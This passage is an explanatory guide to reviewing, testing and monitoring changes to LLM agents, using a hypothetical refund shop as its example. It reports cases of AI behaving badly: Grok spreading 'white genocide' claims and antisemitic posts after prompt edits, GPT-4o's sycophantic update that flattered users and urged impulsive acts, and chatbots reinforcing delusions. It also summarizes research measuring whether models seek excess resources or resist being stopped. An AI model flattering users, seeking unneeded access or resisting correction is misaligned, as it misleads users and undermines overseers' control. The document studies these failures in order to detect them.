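In February 2025, users of X noticed a new line in the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help. Apparently, xAI's process let the employee change the prompt without approval.

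xAI removed the line once users had pointed it out. Babuschkin said that "the system is working as it should", because xAI lets users see Grok's prompts. Open prompts did help here, but users could only find the line after it was already affecting answers. The refund shop can't count on the same help, because its customers don't see its prompt.

The second edit, which caused the "white genocide" replies, went live at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. xAI gave no names and didn't explain how the edit got around its review process, according to VentureBeat.

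Outsiders again noticed the problem first. New York Times reporter Aric Toler first documented the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show, asked Grok "is this true?" and got a reply about white genocide. Newsday (2025) reports that Grok's answers made nearly identical points whatever the question, so Golbeck concluded that someone had hard-coded them. xAI published its explanation nearly two days after the edit.

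If a log had recorded the prompt's hash with each reply, checking it against a list of approved hashes would have flagged either edit at Grok's first reply after the change. This assumes that whoever avoided review couldn't also add the new hash to the list.

After the May edit, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so the public could review every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a 24-hour team to respond to bad answers.

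xAI kept the first promise for a while, though with gaps. On 7 July 2025, an update to other code in Grok's system began adding old instructions that the company had meant to retire. Grok posted antisemitic messages, and the update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI blamed three lines in particular. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that one of them didn't appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison suggested publishing them automatically whenever they went live.

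Later that month xAI did publish another prompt change, which told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* found that xAI was regularly publishing the full text of its prompts. Of the seven other companies it assessed, only Anthropic published any prompts for its main models.

Publication then seems to have stopped. In September 2026, the company's GitHub page, now under the name SpaceXAI, showed updates to other projects that month but none to the Grok prompts since 18 November 2025. This would be consistent with the promise if the prompts hadn't changed since, but Grok's behaviour did change. For *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific claim about ethnic groups from 0 to 100. In late November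 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast gave an average of about 72 on the web and 75 through the developer interface. In February 2026, the developer version still gave 75, but 13 of 15 answers on the web were 0. Something other than the prompt may have caused this, and Scarso and colleagues read the zeros as a malfunction, but the published prompts don't explain the change.

There is little public evidence about the extra checks. The July failure came from a code update, which a review of prompt edits might not have covered.

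As for the round-the-clock team, xAI (2025) wrote in its December risk framework that it monitors public interactions with Grok and responds rapidly. But the July update ran for 16 hours, and the company took two weeks to add safeguards after users made sexualized images of women and children with Grok, according to Lawfare.

### What the comparison misses

Comparing hashes can't detect when an approved change has an unexpected effect. Over the July 4 weekend in 2025, xAI added a line to its public prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the antisemitic posts followed within days. xAI blamed the old instructions for the posts, so it's unclear how much the new line contributed. If the company had approved the line, its hash would have matched. The same is true of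 the line about answer length that Anthropic added to its coding agent in 2026. Running logged cases through a change before release can reveal such effects.

The hash also misses any text that the harness inserts after computing it. If xAI had hashed only the prompt file, it could have missed the July failure in this way. Because the decision record holds the full request, the shop can check for such text. It can fill in the approved template with the logged customer message, memory notes and other values, then compare the result with the request that the model received. Any extra text in the request came from somewhere else. This comparison doesn't show whether the inserted values are harmless, since a memory note can contain an instruction.

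The shop can't hash a model it doesn't hold, so the bundle hash stays the same when the provider puts a new version behind the name "shop-model". Comparing the reported model name with the approved one reveals the change only if the provider changes that name with each new version.

Grok may have undergone such a hidden change. According to The Decoder, tests in April 2025 found that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, though xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI was using other controls, such as further training. The public could read the prompt but couldn't check those other controls.

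### Emergency edits

Strict review can do harm by delaying the fix for a fault that is already hurting people. If the refund agent starts paying every claim twice at 2 a.m. and the only approver is asleep, the shop loses money until morning. Staff who expect this delay may also bypass review, leaving the shop with no review or record of their changes.

But almost any edit can seem urgent to the person making it. The person who made the February edit at xAI thought it would help, and the shop's manager had a good reason to clear the queue. The manager's mistake was leaving the change in place.

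The usual compromise is to let one person make a temporary change and have someone else review it afterwards. For the refund shop, it could work like this:

- The person on duty enters the change, a reason and an end time no more than 24 hours away.
- The release software adds the new hash to the approved list until that time, marked as an emergency.
- When the time runs out, the harness returns to the last fully approved bundle by itself.
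- A second person reviews the change the next working day, along with the decisions made under it. To keep the change, the shop has to put it through the normal procedure.

The automatic return prevents the manager's mistake, since a reminder to restore the limit is as easy to forget as the limit itself. NovaFabric has a similar exception for approving its records of agent runs. An authorized approver can sign a bypass for one record. The signature includes an expiry time, so nobody can extend the bypass unnoticed. The bypass doesn't work unless the software has written it to the audit log.

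The shop can also require fewer approvals for emergency changes that make a rule stricter. In NovaFabric, one person can strengthen the protection on a label, but weakening it takes two. Similarly, one employee could lower the refund limit to $50 at 2 a.m., which only sends more requests to a person, but raising it to $500 would need a second signature. Stricter settings make customers wait longer, but the shop can undo a delay more easily than a wrong payment.

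Restoring an earlier bundle should be quick too. NovaFabric lets an operator restore a version without the usual policy check if the history shows that it was once in production. This is sensible in most emergencies, but the shop may have withdrawn an old bundle because it was faulty, or may never have tested it with the current model. The shop should mark faulty bundles as unavailable so that nobody restores one in a hurry.

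## Testing a change on logged cases

Before it releases a change, the shop can replay old cases from the log with and without it. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose cases from the log before anyone has seen how the new version treats them.
2. Replay each case under the old version and the new one.
3. Count the flips in each direction, and count any replays that stopped early separately.
4. Measure the noise floor by comparing the old version with itself. Until then, the shop shouldn't subtract anything from the flip count or dismiss a flip as chance.
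5. Read the flipped cases.
6. Decide whether to release the new version, and record the reason.

### What the flip rate measures

The flip rate is an estimate of *D*, the chance that two versions disagree about a request. For *n* logged cases:

flip rate = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*g*₀(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *g*₁(*x*ᵢ)]

Here *g*₀(*x*ᵢ) is the outcome of case *i* under the old version, and *g*₁(*x*ᵢ) is its outcome under the new one. The bracket equals 1 if the outcomes differ and 0 if they match.

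*D* misses changes within one type of outcome. If the refund agent still refuses a claim but now gives the customer a false reason, the case doesn't count as a flip. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the correctness of answers separately. The shop can also count any change of more than $5 in the refund as a flip.

The flip rate gives a $5 refund the same weight as a $5,000 one. It can also hide a large change in a small group. If 50 of 2,000 cases flip, the rate is 2.5%, but all 50 might come from the 100 customers who wrote in Spanish.

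### A worked example

Suppose the shop wants to raise the amount limit from $200 to $220 and lower the fraud threshold from 0.80 to 0.79. It takes 2,000 cases from December and January and re-evaluates the rules on the logged amounts and scores, without running the language model or the classifier. The agent refuses 200 of the cases under both versions. The other 1,800 come out like this:

| | New rules: paid | New rules: sent to a person |
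|---|---|---|
| Old rules: paid | 1,486 | 14 |
| Old rules: sent to a person | 38 | 262 |

The agent paid 1,500 cases under the old rules and pays 1,524 under the new ones, so the payment rate rises from 75.0% to 76.2%. But the decision changed in 52 cases, or 2.6%, with 38 going from unpaid to paid and 14 from paid to unpaid. The payment rate rises by only 1.2 points because the changes in opposite directions partly cancel out.

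McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether flips lean in one direction by more than chance would explain. It ignores the cases that came out the same. If the new rules had no overall tendency to pay more or less often, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With *b* flips towards payment and *c* away from it, the test statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (38 − 14)² / 52 = 24² / 52 ≈ 11.1

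This gives a *p*-value of about 0.001, meaning that a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 1,000 tries if flips in either direction were equally likely.

Comparing 75.0% with 76.2% as if they came from two separate groups of customers would give a *p*-value of about 0.4 and no evidence of a change. That calculation allows for differences between the groups, but here the customers are the same. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mistake in comparisons of language models and estimates that it typically overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

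Similar totals hid a lopsided difference in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of how models change their answers when users push back. Two kinds of pushback changed one model's answers at rates less than a percentage point apart. But among the questions where only one of the two changed the answer, one kind did so about three times as often as the other.

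The formula above is an approximation that works poorly with few flips. When there are fewer than 25, *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses an exact version of the test, which computes the coin-toss probabilities directly. If 9 cases flip one way and 3 the other, the exact *p*-value is about 0.15. The split is about as lopsided as 38 to 14, but 12 flips are too few to rule out chance.

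The same rules always give the same result on the same logged values, so all 52 customers would have been treated differently. The test for chance is needed to extend the result to other customers. The 2,000 cases are a sample of the requests the shop might receive, and another sample would contain a different mix of refunds between $200 and $220. The test indicates that the rise in the payment rate would probably persist, and the 95% interval for that rise runs from about 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points.

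Seeing no flips doesn't prove that nothing changed, even though McNemar's test then gives a *p*-value of 1. If the true flip rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no flips in 2,000 random cases is (1 − *r*)²⁰⁰⁰. This stays above 5% until *r* reaches about 0.15%, so seeing no flips doesn't rule out a rate that high. At 1,000 requests a month, a 0.15% flip rate would affect about 18 customers a year.

These numbers don't show whether the new rules are better, so someone has to read the flips. Suppose staff approved 35 of the 38 requests that the agent would now pay by itself, and refused 3. Over two months, the edit would save staff a net 24 reviews and cost up to $660 in payments that they would have stopped. The shop might reasonably accept or reject that tradeoff.

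### When the model runs again

If the change is to the model or the system prompt, the shop needs live reruns, and some cases will flip by chance. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues measured how often this happens with a simulated medical agent in *Instability Floors* (2026). They ran 16 invented patient cases ten times each with nothing changed, recorded six yes-or-no actions per case, and compared every pair of runs. The action differed in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, perhaps because the prompt gave no criteria for that advice. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

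The shop therefore can't use a noise floor measured on someone else's agent. It should measure its own, separately for each kind of decision and on many cases. An earlier trial by Bellibatlu and colleagues, with only four patients, gave 13.6% instead of 8.7%.

Even a well-measured floor is easy to misuse. Suppose the old version pays a certain claim with probability *p* and the new version with probability *q*. Two runs of the old version disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two runs of the new one with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the chance of a flip between versions is the average of these two floors plus the square of the change:

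P(flip) = ½[2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*q*(1 − *q*)] + (*q* − *p*)²

If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.6, the customer's chance of payment rises by 10 points. Two runs of the old version disagree 50% of the time. A run of the old version and a run of the new one also disagree 50% of the time, so the flip rate equals the old version's floor. Measuring the new version's floor as well helps only a little, because the two floors average 49% and the flip rate is just one point higher. A flip rate well above the floor is good evidence of a change, but one at or below the floor doesn't show that nothing changed.

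The direction of the flips is more informative. Suppose a new system prompt produces the same counts as the rule edit, and the old version compared with itself happens to produce just as many flips:

| Comparison | Flips towards payment | Flips away from it | Flip rate | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version with itself | 27 | 25 | 2.6% | 0.08 |
| Old version with new | 38 | 14 | 2.6% | 11.1 |

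Both comparisons have the same flip rate, but only the second has more flips towards payment than away from it. McNemar's test is still valid with one run of each version per case, because chance flips are equally likely to go either way when the probabilities haven't changed.

Kübler and colleagues found a real pair like this when they tested the Llama 3.1 8B model on about 25,000 questions. Rerunning it unchanged flipped 1.3% of the scores between right and wrong, and moving it to a different type of processor flipped 2.7%. They then tried two ways of making the model cheaper to run by storing numbers less precisely. These flipped 8.7% and 9.0% of the scores, so a limit on the flip rate would have treated them alike, but only the second changed accuracy, lowering it by 0.8 points (*p* ≈ 0.00002).

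McNemar's test can miss real changes in opposite directions because they can cancel out. If a new prompt makes the agent stricter with new customers and more lenient with regulars, and 26 cases flip each way, the statistic is zero. The shop should run the test separately for each group it cares about. To find out whether a particular case has changed, it has to run that case many times under each version.

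Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend mixing the runs of the two versions in random order and recording the time of each. If the shop instead ran the old version on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, a change the provider made overnight would look like an effect of the prompt. They also advise testing at the settings used for customers. Setting the temperature to zero removes much of the noise, but the refund agent runs at 0.2, so the shop would be testing a different configuration from the one customers get.

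### Choosing the cases

A random sample of recent requests gives an unbiased estimate of the flip rate, but most of the sample will be easy cases that no plausible change would flip. Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping these. They ran a model ten times on a large question set with some added randomness, and nearly half the questions gave the same result every time. The remaining questions still contained 89% of the flips caused by one modification and 86% of those caused by another.

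For the refund agent, the cases most likely to flip are those near a threshold, such as a $195 refund or a score of 0.78. Testing only these would be risky because between 11% and 14% of the flips in that experiment came from questions that had looked stable, and a bug in the harness could flip refunds that nobody considered borderline.

Rare but serious cases need deliberate selection too. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a test on 1 million would probably miss. They suggest picking more of the risky cases and then correcting for it. The correction is a weighted average. If group *h* makes up a share *w*ₕ of real requests and has a flip rate *d*ₕ in the test, the overall flip rate is Σ *w*ₕ*d*ₕ. Here is how that might work with 1,000 cases from the past year:

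| Group | Share of real requests | Cases tested | Flips | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score or amount near a limit | 6% | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| Refund above $1,000 | 1% | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Everything else | 93% | 600 | 3 | 0.5% |

The raw flip rate is 65 out of 1,000, or 6.5%. The weighted rate is about 1.7%, which is what customers as a whole would experience. The shop should still read both flips above $1,000, even though they add little to the average.

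Cases also become outdated, since a request from two years ago may concern a product that the shop no longer sells. Williams and colleagues' forecasts of how often new OpenAI models would misbehave were off by an average factor of 1.75 with recent conversations and 2.44 with public ones from 2023 and 2024. The two sets differ in more than age, but the result is consistent with recent cases predicting better. Old cases are still useful for comparisons over time, so Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on both a permanent set and a fresh one.

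Refused claims are harder to learn from, because the shop never sees what would have happened if it had paid. Suppose a new version pays 20 claims that staff refused as suspicious. The shop can tell from the log that staff disagreed with the new version, but not who was right. It sometimes discovers a wrongful payment later, when the same customer makes repeated claims, but it usually doesn't discover a wrongful refusal, since an honest customer may just shop elsewhere. If the shop tested only on cases whose true outcome it knew, it would leave out most of the people it might have treated unfairly. It could ask a second employee to judge a sample of refused claims without seeing the first decision. It could also pay a small random share of refused claims under $30 and see how many turn out to be fraudulent.

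The log has a similar gap wherever the harness blocked an action. The $195 lamp refund never reached the payment company, so the log has no response from the company. If the shop tests a bundle without the rule that blocked the refund, the replay should end at the attempted refund and count as a flip.

### How small a change a test can detect

A report that a change had no effect means little without an estimate of how large an effect the test could have missed. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) treats a set of test questions like a laboratory scale, which a technician checks against itself and against known weights before trusting it.

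Kaplan wrote 30 questions about whether a model would seek more resources or access than its task needs, and another 30 about whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each question came in six wordings. A third set had 35 harmful requests that the model should refuse. A separate language model labeled the answers, and the score was the share labeled aligned.

To check the test's consistency, Kaplan ran every version of the models twice. On the questions about resources, the two runs typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, as expected by chance. To test models with known weights, Kaplan trained two small open models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Llama 3.1 8B's share of aligned answers to the resource questions was 31 points lower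 after training on only harmful answers than after training on only correct ones.

The smallest change that such a test will detect 80% of the time is 2.8 times the standard error. This was roughly 3 to 11 points on the resource and oversight questions, depending on the model and its settings, and 11 to 23 points on the harmful requests. Most of the noise came from the models rather than the labeling, so adding questions would help more than improving the judge, though halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

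The same formula applies to the refund test. With 2,000 cases and a flip rate of 2.6%, the standard error is about 0.36 points, so the test can reliably detect a change of about 1 point in the payment rate. Detecting a change of 0.4 points would take about 13,000 cases, which is more than a year of the shop's requests. The shop should not count ten messages from one customer as ten cases, just as Kaplan's analysis didn't count the six wordings of one question as six independent questions.

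Kaplan found that when three-quarters of the training answers were harmful, the other model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored within about 3 points of its score after harmless training. With its reasoning switched off, the same model scored 30 points lower. A company that tests an agent with reasoning on and later shortens the reasoning to save money would be running a configuration it hasn't tested.

These experiments used small, deliberately trained models and chat questions that looked like tests. Kaplan didn't try the instrument on providers' updates or on agents that use tools, so the exact figures won't carry over to the refund agent, though the practice of stating a test's resolution does.

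### Release gates

A release gate is a check that a new version must pass before customers see it. Chishti and colleagues propose building gates from "production contracts", which are written requirements with measurable limits. The operator groups test cases by the kind of harm a failure would cause and scores each group separately, so that an improvement in one can't hide a failure in another. If any group misses its limit, the gate holds the update for review.

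Their example is a coding assistant. Its database code must pass more than 95% of tests, including some mandatory ones, all of its structured output must have the right format, and none of its code may contain a security violation. When they tried 25 prompts on seven Claude models, database and login code stayed fairly stable between models, but structured output often broke. For the refund agent, a contract might forbid any refund above the amount paid and limit the change in the payment rate to 1 point.

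Chishti and colleagues chose their limits by intuition and say that setting them well is an unsolved problem. Strict limits cause false alarms, and loose ones let failures through. Even a limit of zero violations can let failures through when few cases are tested, since zero violations in 25 independent cases is consistent with a true violation rate of up to 11%.

A change that passes the gate usually goes to a small live trial. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends comparing a new prompt's test results with the previous version's, then giving it to 5–10% of users for 24 to 48 hours and rolling back if results get worse. The live trial matters because replay leaves some things untested. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer service agents in simulated conversations before release. A batch of 100 conversations takes less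 than ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool calls. But tools that change anything return made-up responses in these tests, so the bank can't tell whether the real tools would work.

### An update that passed its tests

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks before release did not stop the update.

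OpenAI's tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests, although its staff had discussed the risk. The company chose to rely on the good results despite the testers' doubts.

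The release reached everyone on 25 April. By Sunday the 27th the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The refund shop faces the same risk if it tests a new prompt and a new threshold separately and then releases both. It should replay its logged cases with the exact combination it plans to release.

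Replaying logged conversations would not have caught the problem automatically, because the model answered both before and after the update, and a flip rate based on types of action would have stayed near zero. A person who read 50 pairs of old and new answers might well have noticed it, as OpenAI's testers partly did. The company has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

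### Small changes that add up

A gate that compares each version with the one before it can pass a long series of small changes. Suppose the shop makes ten releases that each raise the payment rate by 0.4 points. Every release passes a limit of 1 point, but together they raise the rate by 4 points. This is rule drift because nobody approved the total rise, even though each release was approved.

McNemar's test doesn't solve this if the shop applies it only to consecutive versions. With 2,000 cases, a rise of 0.4 percentage points might come from 20 flips towards payment and 12 away from it. The statistic is then 8²/32 = 2, with a *p*-value of about 0.16, so no single release looks suspicious. Between the first version and the last, the net change is 80 cases out of at most 320 flips, which gives a statistic of at least 20. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce a value that high.

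The shop can solve this by comparing every later version with a fixed baseline, which consists of an approved version and case set. The third release would then be 1.2 points above the baseline and fail the gate.

Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one approved, a series of slightly worse drugs can all pass. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic software. Each proposed update made one of two accuracy measures 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the measures switched places with each update. Every update was acceptable compared with the one before, but a policy that compared updates only with the latest approved version ended up with software that was clearly worse on both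 measures.

Comparing only with the first version has a drawback too. In a second simulation, the software improved for a while, then alternately worsened and improved. A policy that compared updates only with the original version approved almost all of them, because even a much worse update still beat the weak original. Requiring each update to be acceptable against all previously approved versions controlled the decline. The shop can get much of the benefit by comparing each release with both the fixed baseline and the previous version.

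The baseline will eventually need replacing. If the shop deliberately shortens its time limit for claims from 30 days to 14, the old baseline will flag every claim made between days 15 and 30, and those flips could hide others. Feng and colleagues allow a new version to become the standard only if it is already approved and has proved better than the old standard, not merely about as good. Neither a higher nor a lower payment rate is better in itself, so a person must decide instead. Before the baseline changes, a named approver should see every difference between the old and new baselines, including the flipped cases, and accept all of them. Renewing the baseline every quarter by default, or whenever a release fails the gate, would bring back the original drift problem in larger steps.

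The shop may also lose its baseline if the provider retires the model. While the old model still runs, the shop should run it several times on a fresh set of cases and store the results. It can then compare later versions with the old model on those cases, using the variation between the repeated runs as the noise floor, but it won't be able to test the old model on new cases.

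## Detecting changes that nobody announced

A release gate runs only when someone proposes a release. If the provider puts a new model behind the name "shop-model", nobody at the refund shop proposes anything, so no test runs. The approval records don't reveal the change either, because the bundle hash and the model name still match the approved ones. To find such a change, the shop has to watch what the model does. It can send the model the same short prompts every hour, track the decisions that real customers get, and rerun old cases every week.

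### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall call an update silent if it materially affects behaviour and the provider publishes nothing that ties it to a named version and a date. They scored nine companies on 29 questions about disclosure, using public documents and each company's API, the interface through which a customer's software calls a model. The average score was 44% of the possible points. These are some of the results:

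| Practice | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 |
| Keeps a public list of changes | 8 |
| Documents a name that customers can pin to one version | 5 |
| Publishes which version each general name now points to | 2 |
| Marks safety-relevant changes in its list | 2 |
| Lets an outsider confirm that the model it serves is the one it evaluated | 0 |

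The scores measure disclosure, not how often models change, but they still suggest that the shop should use a pinned model name if its provider offers one. A pinned name doesn't prove that the model is unchanged, because the name in each reply is only the provider's own statement. Some proof is technically possible. For example, Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents, and customers can keep calling old versions by their hashes.

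### Evidence that models change under one name

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found that the behaviour of gpt-5-chat-latest, a ChatGPT-5 model, changed greatly while its name stayed the same. In early October 2025 they tested it in 14 conversations where another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They compared the results with those of an earlier project, which had used the same 14 openings in mid-August. In August, harmful behaviours such as flattery and reinforcing delusions outnumbered helpful ones, such as pushing back, by about ten to one. In October, helpful behaviours outnumbered harmful ones by about as much. ChatGPT-4o hardly changed between the two tests, so a difference in testing method is a less likely explanation. Customers can tell from the word "latest" that the model may change, but they can't tell when it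 has.

A model can also behave differently because of a fault in the provider's servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug that began on 5 August 2025 and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. The bug affected 0.8% of requests at first, then 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic. The company's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Growing complaints led Anthropic to investigate.

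*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) reported large differences between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although these were publicly identified as separate versions.

### Log-probability tracking

A probe test sends a model the same short prompts on a schedule and checks whether the answers have changed. The prompts don't have to concern the agent's own task, such as handling refunds. Most changes to a model, including further training or storing its weights less precisely, alter all of its weights, so they are likely to affect the answer to almost any prompt.

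Running full benchmarks on a schedule is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) reports that a project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The paper proposes a method that needs only one token of output.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. These log probabilities hold more information than the text. If the probability of "Yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the model will usually still write "Yes", but the log probability of "Yes" falls from −0.11 to −0.36.

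Log probabilities also vary slightly between identical requests, partly because of changing batch sizes, so the method can't simply check whether they are equal. It works like this:

1. Send the prompt "x", ask for one token, and store the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Providers return between 5 and 20 of them.
2. Repeat this to get two groups of replies, such as yesterday's 24 hourly ones and today's.
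3. Average each token's log probability within each group. If a token is missing from a reply, use the lowest value in that reply.
4. Find the difference between the two averages for each token, ignoring its sign, and average these differences. The result is *S*.
5. Pool all the replies, split them at random into two groups many times, and calculate *S* for each split. The *p*-value is the share of random splits with an *S* at least as large as the real one.

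Here is an invented example with three tokens:

| Token | Yesterday's average | Today's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | −0.50 | −0.90 | 0.40 |
| It | −1.60 | −1.10 | 0.50 |
| I | −2.30 | −2.60 | 0.30 |

*S* is 0.40. If only 2 of 1,000 random splits give a value that high, *p* is 0.002, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

To measure the method's accuracy, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models. They removed some weights, added random noise or trained the model further, in some cases by a single step. They then compared the method with two rivals:

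| Method | What it compares | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Benchmark questions | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Text of the answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

AUC is the chance that a method gives a higher score when it compares a model with an altered version than when it compares the model with itself. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The margins of error for the top two methods overlap, so log-probability tracking may not be more accurate than the algebra questions, but it is over 1,000 times cheaper than either of the other methods.

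### Changes found at real providers

Chauvin and colleagues then ran the probe every hour for more than four months on 189 endpoints, each of which is one model offered by one provider. They found 37 likely changes:

| Provider | Likely changes | Changes per year of tracking | Endpoints | Combined years of tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
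| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 were to open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because anyone can download them. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier changes, Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, so most of the changes are unconfirmed. The researchers counted a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so they probably missed smaller ones. They found no changes at OpenAI large enough to count.

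Many customers can't use this method because only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned log probabilities. A provider can also block such probes, deliberately or not. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, but not on its own API.

### Probes that need only text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a cheap probe that needs only the model's text output. It uses border inputs, prompts for which two candidates for the first output token are almost equally likely. At temperature zero, an unchanged model sometimes produces one and sometimes the other because of tiny variations in its arithmetic. After even a small change to the model, it usually produces the same one every time.

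To set up the probe, a program sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps five that got more than one answer. It records 50 answers to each of the five. At every later check, it sends the five prompts three times each and compares the new mix of answers with the recorded mix.

Suppose five prompts each used to get "A" and "B" equally often. Three new answers to one prompt will all agree by chance a quarter of the time, so agreement on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. The chance that this happens with all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%.

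With hourly checks, the method detected altered models with an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best text-only method scored 0.61 at that cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. In a live trial, daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found 8 lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the host Together AI, which on 29 January had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion parameters.

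The trial covered mostly cheap models, and a company that uses a leading model may have more trouble. If the model reasons before it answers and the provider hides the reasoning, the probe has no access to the first token. Turning reasoning off for the probe would test a different configuration from the one customers get.

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) compare writing style instead. They had models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, then measured features such as emotional tone and range of vocabulary. To check whether each feature differed between two batches of text, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, not just averages. This method could distinguish one model from another, but they mostly compared separate models, which should be much easier to tell apart than two versions of one model. It also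 needs far more text than fifteen one-token answers.

### A changed model may apply the rules as before

When a probe raises an alarm, something behind the model's name has changed, but the agent may still apply the shop's rules as before. Log-probability tracking can't distinguish new weights from new processors. On one endpoint at Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same but belonged to different tokens, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. A refund agent would probably decide every case the same way after that change.

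Probes can also miss changes that matter. In spring 2026, Anthropic changed the default settings, session handling and prompt of its coding agent but not the API, so probes of the API would have found nothing wrong. Rare faults are hard to catch too. When Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of requests, an hourly probe would have reached a wrong server about once every five days, assuming probes were as likely to be misrouted as other requests.

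The fraud classifier is easier to probe than the language model because it should always give the same input the same score, apart from rounding. The shop can have the vendor re-score the same 50 logged inputs every night.

### Control charts for real decisions

The shop can also monitor the agent's real decisions, which are already in the log. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes such monitoring as change-point detection, which aims to raise an alarm soon after a shift while keeping false alarms rare. A common tool is the control chart, which plots a figure such as the daily payment rate against limits based on data from a stable period.

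Consider a larger shop whose agent handles 500 refund requests a day and normally pays 70% of them. The daily rate varies by chance, with a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.0205

or 2.05 percentage points. Then the provider updates the model, and the underlying rate falls to 67%.

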